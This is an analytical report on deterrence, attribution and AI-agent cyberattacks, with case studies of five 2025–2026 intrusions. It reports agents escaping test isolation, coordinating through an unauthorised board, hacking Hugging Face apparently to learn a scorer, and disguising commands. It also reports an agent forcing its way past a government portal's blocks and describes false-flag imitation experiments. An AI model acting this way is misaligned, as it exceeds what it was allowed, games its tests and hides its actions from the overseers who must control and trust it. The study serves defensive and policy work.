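# Whether deterrence and attribution can restrain AI-enabled or autonomous cyberattackers

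## What must be true of an attacker for deterrence to work?

Deterrence means discouraging people from doing something by making them expect to lose more than they gain. Lawrence Freedman, a scholar of war, traces the idea to criminology in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2021 book on deterrence. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham assumed that criminals were rational enough to weigh punishment against the proceeds of crime, and he proposed the word "determent". Most of the modern theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists were trying to work out how to prevent a nuclear war.

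Those strategists distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to retaliate after an attack, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed or makes it require too many resources. Punishment came to dominate the theory because nobody had a good defence against nuclear missiles. Computer networks made punishment harder to rely on. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. The political scientist Joseph Nye cites that remark in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016) to explain why many analysts doubted that threats could work against hackers. Their doubt concerns attribution, which is the task of identifying the machine, account, person or sponsor responsible for an attack.

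AI agents, which are AI models that plan and act over many steps using connected tools, raise a further difficulty for deterrence. A state or a criminal can use one to attack with less labour, and an agent may also attack without being ordered to. Whether deterrence can restrain any of these attackers depends on what it requires of them.

Successful deterrence is hard to observe. Freedman points out that when no attack comes, the threat may have worked, or the other side may never have intended to attack.

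### Deterrence, hardening and disruption

A defender can stop an attack without deterring anyone. Hardening means removing weaknesses before an attack, for example by patching software or limiting what an account may do. A patch keeps out intruders even if they don't know about it. Hardening becomes deterrence by denial only when would-be attackers don't try because they expect to fail or to spend too much.

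Disruption takes away an attacker's means, such as servers, accounts or money, whether or not the attacker feels discouraged. *FY2018 Q4 Combat Cyber Threats*, a US government progress report on cybercrime, defines it as "interrupting or inhibiting a threat actor" and lists it separately from deterrence. Police forces now use disruption often. *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes American, British and Australian agencies seizing, rerouting or blocking the technology that criminals use. One example is the 2021 takedown of the botnet, or network of infected devices under remote control, that spread the Emotet malware. A contributor to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, writes that such operations focus less on arrests because many of the criminals work from countries, such as Russia, that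 do not cooperate with American authorities.

In its Cyber Strategy of September 2026, the FBI tries to deter adversaries by warning of "determined pursuit and real consequences", and it also looks for opportunities to disrupt them. The distinction matters because a gang that has decided attacking isn't worthwhile has no reason to resume until the risks or rewards change, whereas one that has only lost its servers can rent new ones. RUSI's article treats that kind of recovery as likely.

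### The attacker's sum

That bargain can be put as a formula. A would-be attacker goes ahead if

pB − c − qS > R

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is the gain if it does, and c is what the attacker spends on the attempt. The chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker is q, and S is the penalty. R is the value to the attacker, positive or negative, of leaving the target alone.

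A hypothetical criminal sees a 5% chance of extracting $100,000 from a company. Preparing the attack costs $1,000. The criminal puts the chance of being identified and punished at 0.3%, and the penalty, including prison, at the equivalent of $1m. Holding back brings nothing, so R is zero. The expected gain is $5,000 and the expected penalty is $3,000, which leaves an expected profit of $1,000 after the cost of preparation.

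If the company halves the chance of success, the expected gain drops to $2,500 and the criminal loses $1,500 on average. The police can also make the attack unprofitable by raising q above 0.4%, because the expected penalty then exceeds $4,000.

Now suppose that an AI agent does the preparation and c falls to $10.

| Case | p | q | Value of attacking when c = $1,000 | Value of attacking when c = $10 |
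|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.3% | +$1,000 | +$1,990 |
| Better defences | 2.5% | 0.3% | −$1,500 | −$510 |
| Better policing | 5% | 0.45% | −$500 | +$490 |

The better defences still stop the attack, though by a smaller margin. The better policing no longer stops it, because the police now have to raise q above 0.499%. The price of an attempt matters far more when nobody fears punishment at all. If q is zero, a criminal who pays $1,000 for each attempt needs a success rate above 1% to make money, while one who pays $10 needs a rate above only 0.01%, or one attempt in ten thousand. Few defenders can keep attackers below that rate, so as attempts get cheaper, discouraging attackers depends more on the threat of punishment.

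Attribution is only one part of q. If investigators identify one attacker in ten, and courts or governments punish three in a hundred of those, q is 0.3%. Doubling either rate doubles q if the other stays the same, but identifying more attackers whom no court or government can punish does not raise q.

The formula also ignores attitudes to risk. It treats a 0.3% chance of losing $1m as equal to a certain loss of $3,000, but a cautious person would probably fear the gamble more and a reckless one less. Every quantity in the formula is also the attacker's estimate, so an attacker who believes the police catch nobody won't be deterred, even if they catch one attacker in fifty. Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, calls perceptions the dominant variable in whether deterrence succeeds.

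### Four ways to change the sum

Nye counts four mechanisms that can dissuade an attacker: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Purists would reserve the word "deterrence" for punishment, or for punishment and denial. Nye considers this mainly a disagreement about wording, and the formula can include all four.

Punishment works through qS. A government can answer a cyberattack with diplomatic or economic measures, a cyberattack of its own, or physical force. But Nye expects threats of punishment to play a smaller part against cyberattacks than in nuclear strategy, because the attackers are numerous, their identity is often uncertain, and defenders do not always know what an attacker values.

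Denial lowers the attacker's chance of success (p) and raises the expense and effort of attacking (c). Resilience, the victim's ability to limit damage and recover, can also lower the benefit of a successful attack (B). Nye thinks good basic defences can stop most unskilled attackers but not the intelligence service of a major power, which will get through most defences given time and effort.

He also describes an odd case between denial and punishment. The victim of an anonymous attack can publish the attacker's code, so that everyone can patch against it and the tool becomes worthless. The attacker loses most when the tool relied on an expensive zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. The victim can impose this loss without learning who the attacker was.

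Entanglement refers to ties that make a successful attack hurt the attacker as well. Eva Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019), in *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compare it to sharing a rowboat with an adversary, where drilling a hole on the adversary's side would sink both. Nye gives an example from 2009, when China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank objected that China would bear large costs itself, and the government sided with the bank. In the formula, entanglement lowers B, because the attacker shares the damage, and raises R, because the existing state of affairs is worth keeping. It does little to deter a country such as North Korea, which has few ties to the world economy.

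An attack that violates a norm damages the attacker's reputation, which acts as another penalty and so belongs in S. Nye sees more promise in a taboo on certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, than in a ban on certain programs, because a weapon and a harmless tool may differ by only a single line of code.

Norms need "some degree of attribution" to deter, as Nye grants in his article, although its abstract says that attribution problems do not hinder denial, entanglement or norms. An attacker loses standing only with people who believe it carried out the attack, so the reputational penalty must be multiplied by something like q, the probability of attribution. Denial and entanglement do not depend on q. Uribe and colleagues also count it as an advantage of denial that it works without rapid, confident attribution.

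### What deterrence takes for granted

The whole formula describes an attacker only if the attacker weighs consequences, has something to lose, learns of the threat, controls its own actions, and expects the defender to spare it if it holds back.

To be deterred, an attacker must weigh consequences, even if imperfectly, so that it is less likely to attack when an attack becomes less worthwhile. Even governments sometimes fail to do this. Mazarr cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States. He interprets such wishful thinking as a way to justify a decision already made.

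S cannot exceed what the attacker has to lose. Suppose the invented criminal has $50,000 in savings and lives where no court will order an arrest, so only the savings are at risk. The expected penalty falls from $3,000 to $150, and the value of the attack rises from $1,000 to $3,850. Announcing a larger fine would not increase the expected penalty, because the criminal could not pay it.

According to Uribe and colleagues, the defender must also communicate the threat and be able to carry it out, and the adversary must find it credible. Mazarr partly blames vague American warnings for the failure to deter the invasions of South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. He adds that classic studies mostly rate denial as more reliable than punishment, because an aggressor can see defences in place but may doubt that anyone will be willing to retaliate.

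An attacker must also be able to control its own actions, a requirement that is easy to overlook because the formula has a single decision-maker. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books shaped Cold War deterrence theory, wrote that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. An organisation can lack that control too. Nye suggests that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have different ideas of an acceptable risk, so a warning that alarms the diplomats might not restrain the people carrying out the attacks.

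R, the value of holding back, depends on whether the attacker expects to be spared for doing so. Schelling argued that the threatened pain must appear to its targets to be "contingent on their behaviour". Suppose the invented criminal expects the same 0.3% chance of the same $1m penalty whether or not the attack goes ahead, perhaps because the police are already after the gang for something else. Holding back is then worth −$3,000, so the penalty cancels from both sides of the inequality and the criminal attacks if pB exceeds c. Even the better defences in the table, which cut the expected gain to $2,500, no longer discourage an attack that costs $1,000. Desperation works in a similar way, because an attacker that expects ruin if it does not act will accept a very bad bargain. Mazarr counts Japan in 1941 among the states that had this expectation.

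Deterrence by denial requires less of an attacker than deterrence by punishment. An attacker who has nothing to lose and expects no mercy may still give up on a target that looks impossible to break into. Hardening that simply blocks an attack requires none of the five conditions, because it does not depend on the attacker's choice.

### Four kinds of attacker

Nye says that whether deterrence works in cyberspace depends on "how, who, and what". AI makes the "who" harder to determine. A criminal who uses an AI agent still calculates whether the likely gains outweigh the risks, though the agent changes those gains and risks. When an agent breaks into a system without instructions to do so, it is less clear whose calculation matters, or whether anyone made one.

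States come closest to the kind of attacker that deterrence assumes. They plan, they have assets, and their embassies can receive warnings, although scholars disagree about how far threats have restrained them in practice. The most questionable condition is that a state expects to avoid punishment by holding back. A government already under heavy sanctions may conclude that the sanctions will remain whatever its hackers do. States also differ in how much they have to lose. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, worried less about China damaging infrastructure than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose".

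Criminals who attack for money routinely weigh what they could gain against what they could lose, but they may have nothing to lose, or at least nothing the police can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Publishes First-Ever Cyber Strategy, With Focus on Disrupting Threat Actors* explains that many operate from jurisdictions outside the immediate reach of American law enforcement. Investigators may therefore know a suspect's name and still be unable to impose a penalty.

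The operator of an AI agent, meaning the person or organisation that sets it running, can also cause an attack through carelessness. A careless operator gives the agent an ordinary task with too many permissions or too few limits, and the agent breaks into someone else's system while doing it. Such an operator has a bank account, a legal identity and perhaps a reputation to lose, which is more than many criminals put at risk. But the operator did not expect an attack, so never weighed its consequences, and did not fully control what the agent did.

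A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. It may well weigh consequences in the narrow sense of estimating its chances of getting past a defence and the effort involved. The main doubt is whether it has anything to lose. It has no savings and cannot go to prison, and whether shutting it down or retraining it would count as a penalty depends on its goals. A government would also need a way to communicate a threat to the system, and the system would need a reason to expect that restraint would keep it running.

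## What have attacks run by AI looked like so far?

Until recently, most hackers who used AI used it to speed up work that people still directed, such as writing deceptive emails or summarising stolen data. Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies and governments disclosed five incidents in which AI agents did most or all of the breaking in. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, blamed one on a group working for the Chinese state. In two others, investigators could say little about the attackers beyond the language they seemed to use. The remaining two began inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems without being told to.

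### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes an attempt to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them.

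People chose the targets and built the system that ran Claude. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. A person stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for instance to approve moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check its results.

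Anthropic, rather than the victims, raised the alarm in this case. It was able to because, as the model provider, it runs the model on its own servers and can log what customers do with it. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts involved as it found them, notified organisations that the attackers had targeted, and contacted the authorities. About two months after first noticing the activity, it announced "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It did not publish the evidence for that link, or the technical traces that would let other investigators look for the same group, so others have to take Anthropic's word for the identification.

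### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had got into some of the systems behind its live service and reached internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the intrusion "end to end". The company had reported the matter to the police but did not know who had launched the agents or which model they ran on.

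The agents belonged to OpenAI. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its staff were running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

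From 8 July, agents got around the isolation and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their test, found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed, and broke in between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

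No person directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The best evidence on how they organised themselves comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating through an unauthorised shared message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

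Nobody at OpenAI called off the attack. METR found that activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but it could not establish why so many ended at once.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. The company then used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face says the agents helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, including the order of events and the credentials the intruder had touched.

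Hugging Face learned a good deal about the attack from that analysis, but very little about who was behind it. The agents had worked from many short-lived environments, passed their instructions through public services, and used an account and an application that belonged to outsiders. The company recognised that the system resembled a tool for security research. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. Both guesses were wrong, because the developer had turned off the safeguards itself.

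OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut that service down, made some repairs, and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that the intruder was its own. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems set off another alert. That alert started the successful investigation, although OpenAI says those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

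On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own incident, and reported that its investigation had also turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI machine. Neither company could have made the match as firmly from only its own records. The attribution lag, the time between an attack and the identification of who is responsible, was nine days, counting from the first compromise on 11 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

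This is the best documented of the five cases, though the independent review had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". The transcripts were also not entirely accurate, because in about 7% of those examined the agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale.

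METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the researchers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so the dates of the missed warnings come from OpenAI alone.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government didn't know at the time, and apparently neither did OpenAI. The agent had been asked to research public spending on medicine, whereas the ExploitGym agents had been given a hacking exercise.

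Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian time, it then hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

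Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September, at the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). He said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like". The agent read public and non-public files and wrote what OpenAI described as a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or set up lasting access. Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual, but stressed that the investigation was continuing.

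*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident had potentially compromised three government systems besides the portal. OpenAI's 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also refers to unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural.

OpenAI found the breach when its security team reviewed old records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Attribution was largely settled by then, because OpenAI had caused the intrusion itself. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, still did not know about the breach, and OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing it.

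OpenAI emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs at 2.42am on 10 September. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw in the portal on 15 September and informed the national cyber security centre the same day. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. The public found out 97 days after the breach.

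### The attack on Taiwan's government

In early July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were running their tests, somebody used a team of AI agents to attack government systems in Taiwan. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises the damage that the Israeli security company Dream described in research published on 12 August. In four days the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

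This attacker needed no special access to a leading laboratory's models. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by Tenable, which sells security software, describes a system built from two open-source agent projects, plus software the operator added to coordinate up to eight agents at once. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the agents mapped 21 government systems and changed tactics by themselves when an approach failed.

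How much people helped is less clear. Despite its title, SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes a system that worked "with minimal human steering". OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* uses the more cautious phrase "near-autonomous". A system that needs only occasional direction still saves its operator a great deal of labour, but it isn't fully autonomous. In the campaign that used Claude against 30 targets, the few decisions people made included whether to attack at all.

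The headlines also went beyond the evidence about who was responsible. Dream did not name a person or group, but it found strong signs that the attackers used simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. The Financial Times wrote of "suspected Chinese hackers". Neither identifies a government sponsor, and someone who wanted to mislead investigators could leave Chinese text behind.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident on 13 August and said its monitoring units had first seen the unusual activity in July. The victim had therefore spotted the attack fairly soon, as Hugging Face had. But the ministry did not publicly blame any state, and about six weeks after the operation no one had publicly identified the people behind it.

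### Google's "exploit_agent"

On 16 November 2026, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presents the attack as part of a wider shift among hackers from typing requests into a chatbot to running teams of agents. Otto (2026) gives the details in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

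Google's researchers named the system at the centre of the operation "exploit_agent". It links several agents that run partly on leading AI models and partly on models the attackers host themselves. When the maker of a widely used program publishes a fix, the agents work out what flaw it repairs, write an attack that exploits the flaw, and launch the attack against systems that are still exposed. No person has to approve any of these steps. The operation also included a script that removed rival hackers' footholds from the machines it entered.

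Google's claim of a "first" needs some qualification, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier without any human direction. The claim makes more sense if it covers only deliberate attacks. The attack in Google's case also took human preparation. A configuration file in the system showed where to enter API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service, for "auto-exploitation", so somebody had obtained the keys, set the system up and decided to run it, even if nobody then supervised it.

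The attackers are described as Russian-speaking because the code contains comments in Russian, including one in that file. Victim data on a server the attackers used pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, but those targets do not show whether the attackers were criminals or worked for a government. Otto reports that the tools left plenty of evidence because they favour speed over stealth. Google learned a lot from that evidence about how the system operates, but did not name a person, organisation or state when it published its findings.

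Google also saw attackers use open-source attack frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. It described a China-linked group that was building its own automated system, probably for espionage.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who set the agents running | What people did during the attack | Who discovered it | How far identification got | How long that took |
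|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, detected September 2025 | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Made perhaps 4–6 important decisions per campaign | Anthropic, the model provider | A state sponsor, on Anthropic's word | About 2 months from detection to public naming |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI staff running a hacking test | Nothing | Hugging Face | The company and the models, with matching evidence from both sides | 9 days |
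| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | OpenAI staff setting a research task | No known part in the break-in | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | The company | Up to 54 days, and 83 before OpenAI told the victim |
| Taiwan's government, early July 2026 | Unknown | Little, though accounts differ | Taiwan's digital ministry saw unusual activity in July | Signs that the attackers used simplified Chinese | Nobody publicly named by 13 August |
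| "exploit_agent", reported November 2026 | Unknown | Set the system up beforehand | Google | Russian-language comments in the code | Nobody publicly named by 16 November |

Five cases are too few to show what is typical, and they are not a random sample. Attacks that nobody noticed are missing from the table, and the Medicare breach was nearly one of them. The agency learned of it only because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' runs, searched them weeks later and eventually sent an email. When someone runs an open-weight model on private machines, no provider has records to search. Hackers who care more about stealth than the builders of "exploit_agent" did may also be running similar attacks and leaving less evidence.

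The times in the last column probably make identification look quicker than it is. They exclude the two unsolved attacks, because an attribution lag can be measured only once the case is solved. The two most exact figures come from OpenAI recognising the work of its own agents, which is much easier than finding a stranger who is trying to hide.

Most information about these incidents comes from companies with something to gain or lose. Anthropic, Dream and Google all sell AI or security products, and reports of a new kind of attack can attract customers. OpenAI, by contrast, benefits from showing that its agents did limited damage and that it has the problem under control. The account of the Hugging Face case is the most trustworthy, largely because two companies with different interests agree on the main events and outside researchers saw many of the agents' own records.

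Companies also decide which incidents to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies went against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or falsified results. Many may have harmed nobody outside the company concerned, but they show that the two OpenAI cases are a small selection. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* describes another episode that OpenAI discussed publicly only after the news agency Reuters reported it. OpenAI said then that the industry still lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by its models.

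## How are attacks traced, and does AI make it harder?

The investigations into those five incidents ranged from naming a state sponsor to recognising only a language. Attribution can mean identifying the machine an attack came from, the account or AI model session that controlled it, the person using the account, the organisation that person works for, or the state sponsoring the organisation. A model session is one continuous run of an AI model, which the provider records under a customer's account.

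| Level | Evidence that can establish it | Why an investigation may stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Network addresses, domain names, log files | The attacker hijacked a stranger's computer |
| Account or model session | Registration details, payments, a provider's logs | The account is stolen, or belongs to a reseller |
| Person | Reused usernames, email addresses, photographs | Nobody can connect an alias to a real name |
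| Organisation | Shared code, working hours, choice of targets | Several groups use the same tools |
| Sponsoring state | Intercepted messages, informants, contracts | A group may share a government's aims without taking its orders |

### From a username to an army unit

An investigation from 2014 went through most of these levels. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, started with "cpyy", a username used in a series of break-ins. Registration data connected it to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office", with pictures of military hats and a building that Hartley located in Shanghai. The address was the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army.

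Much of the best evidence comes from mistakes like Chen's photographs. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used to ask for technical help, and that request included an email address containing his real name.

Investigators can sometimes trace servers and payments too. A hijacked computer may reveal little about the hijacker, but if the attacker rented a server, the rental company may have registration details and logs, and the payment may be traceable. The choice of target can also indicate a motive. Stealing credit card numbers suggests organised crime, while stealing military plans suggests an intelligence agency.

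Code and working habits can connect an attack to an organisation. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and a program called Duqu, because the two shared code that few people had. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' systems checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends.

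Connecting an attack to a government often takes evidence from outside the victim's network. In 1998 American officials discovered that someone had been stealing data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. Investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications and human sources. They also searched old aerial and satellite pictures of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

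Contractors complicate the last step. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that a group behind intrusions at American government laboratories worked for a company in Nanjing, whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. An investigator who identifies such a company still has to work out which client, if any, ordered a particular attack.

### A judgement that depends on effort

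Rid and Buchanan, then at King's College London, describe attribution as a matter of degree rather than something investigators either achieve or fail to achieve. They divide the analysis into three layers. The technical layer concerns how the intruder got in, which investigators can often establish from log files. The operational layer concerns the design of the attack and the kind of attacker it required. The strategic layer concerns who was responsible and why, and conclusions there rely more on assumptions. Investigators may therefore be almost sure how a piece of malware works but only fairly confident about which government ordered its use.

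How well an attack can be traced depends on the investigators' skill, money and time, and on how careful the attacker was. It also depends on politics, because a government will spend more on investigating an attack that did serious damage, and it decides for itself when the evidence is good enough to act on. Rid and Buchanan sum this up as "attribution is what states make of it" and warn that officials may see what they expect to see. In their invented example, Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and too readily assume that Iran gave the orders.

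Publishing the evidence lets outsiders check it. Edwards (2017) recalls that many experts doubted the American claim that North Korea had hacked Sony in 2014 until the FBI provided more evidence. Companies and governments often keep their evidence secret to protect their sources. Anthropic may have had this reason when it blamed a Chinese state group without showing how it knew.

Rid and Buchanan conclude that attackers cannot count on staying anonymous after doing serious harm. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, later agreed that states had become better at attribution and that investigators had traced much of the significant activity. This optimism needs some discounting because Rid and Buchanan drew almost all of their examples from published company reports, and companies rarely publish reports on attacks they could not trace.

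### Fewer habits and cheaper disguises

AI weakens some of these clues. Analysts often recognise a hacking group by its preferred techniques, but an AI agent can imitate another group's. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea, using instructions drawn from a public catalogue of each group's methods. The agents attacked two practice networks, where AI defenders had a 30-minute head start.

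All ten attacks on an imitation company network succeeded, but none of the ten on a military network did. In the successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the techniques an agent used appeared in the catalogue entry for the group it was imitating.

The experiment suggests that AI could make it much easier to stage a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work. But it does not show that an analyst would have blamed the wrong country. Real groups share many techniques, so an agent that matches one group's entry may match another's nearly as well. The score also leaves out servers, payments and intelligence, which a convincing false flag would have to fake.

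Attackers could plant false clues long before AI. Edwards notes that anyone can copy, alter or delete digital records, and Rid and Buchanan say that working hours and traces of language are easy to fake. An AI agent saves attackers the labour of keeping up the disguise through a whole operation.

In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control the network, a technique that wasn't typical of any of the five groups. If many hackers use the same model, their attacks may become more alike, which would make it harder to identify attackers by their techniques.

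A group can also use AI to keep changing its own tools. Bitdefender's *SilkParasite* describes seven spying programs used by one group, five of them previously undocumented. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) explains that two of the seven had a similar overall design but were written in different programming languages, as though AI had built both from the same specification. Uren expects it to become much harder to link separate attacks to one group. Bitdefender still linked all seven programs, and had medium confidence that the group was connected to China.

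Sophistication is becoming a less reliable clue as well. Analysts first took the VoidLink malware for the work of a coordinated team, but Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that a single developer built it with a commercial AI coding tool. This came to light through the developer's poor security, not through study of the malware. Among accounts that had misused Claude, Anthropic likewise found that an attacker who can handle every stage of an attack is no longer necessarily an expert. Some signs of wealth should remain, however. Stuxnet's makers needed real centrifuges to test it on, which a coding model cannot supply.

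Agents also need less human contact, so their operators send fewer messages, log in less often and have fewer chances to make a mistake that identifies them. An agent can work through lunch and the weekend, so its hours of activity may not reveal its operator's time zone. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, add that an agent's choices are partly random and hard to explain even afterwards, which makes it harder to reconstruct who was responsible for what.

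### New mistakes and new fingerprints

Agents also make mistakes that a person might have avoided. In 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker's entire workspace open to the internet. The hacker was using the Chinese model DeepSeek through an open-source program called Hermes Agent. In response to a command, the agent had started a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of an isolated folder, which exposed access keys, attack scripts, target lists and logs of the agent's work.

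The hacker had otherwise been fairly careful, emptying folders after use and turning off chat records in one tool. Unit 42 used the exposed files and the hacker's activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to trace the hacker to two aliases and the Chinese city of Zhuhai. It published no real name or sponsor.

A contributor to Lawfare argues that automating complex operations tends to produce clumsier work that is easier to detect. That fits the Zhuhai case and the ample evidence "exploit_agent" left behind. But investigators can't rely on attackers being clumsy, because a disciplined group can let AI write the code and still run its operations carefully, as the SilkParasite case shows. AI-run operations may also become less clumsy as models improve.

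AI-written code has its own telltale features. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found malware with filenames derived from DeepSeek and citation markers left over from AI web searches. These traces clustered by language, working method and type of malware, which helped the company's analysts distinguish between communities of hackers.

Defenders can also provoke an agent into revealing which model and software it runs on. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders. One decoy offers the agent valuable credentials, but first requires it to name its model and write a short record of the change it wants to make. Models word such records differently. Other traps test the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. For example, a trap may delay a reply to see how long the harness will wait.

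The traps identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time, and the right harness from four candidates 92% of the time. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the names became useless, but the models' writing still helped identify them. Knowing the model does not reveal who is using it, because a popular model has many users, but an investigator could learn from it which provider to ask.

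### Finding the account behind an agent

A victim can see what an agent does but not which account is paying for the model. The model provider has the account details but usually cannot see what the agent is doing to other people's systems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step procedure for linking the agent's activity to the account, in which investigators plant a "canary", a distinctive signal that will turn up in the provider's logs.

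1. An authorised investigator acting for the victim hides signals in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or a reply to a message. If the agent does not accept messages, the investigator has to predict where it will go next.
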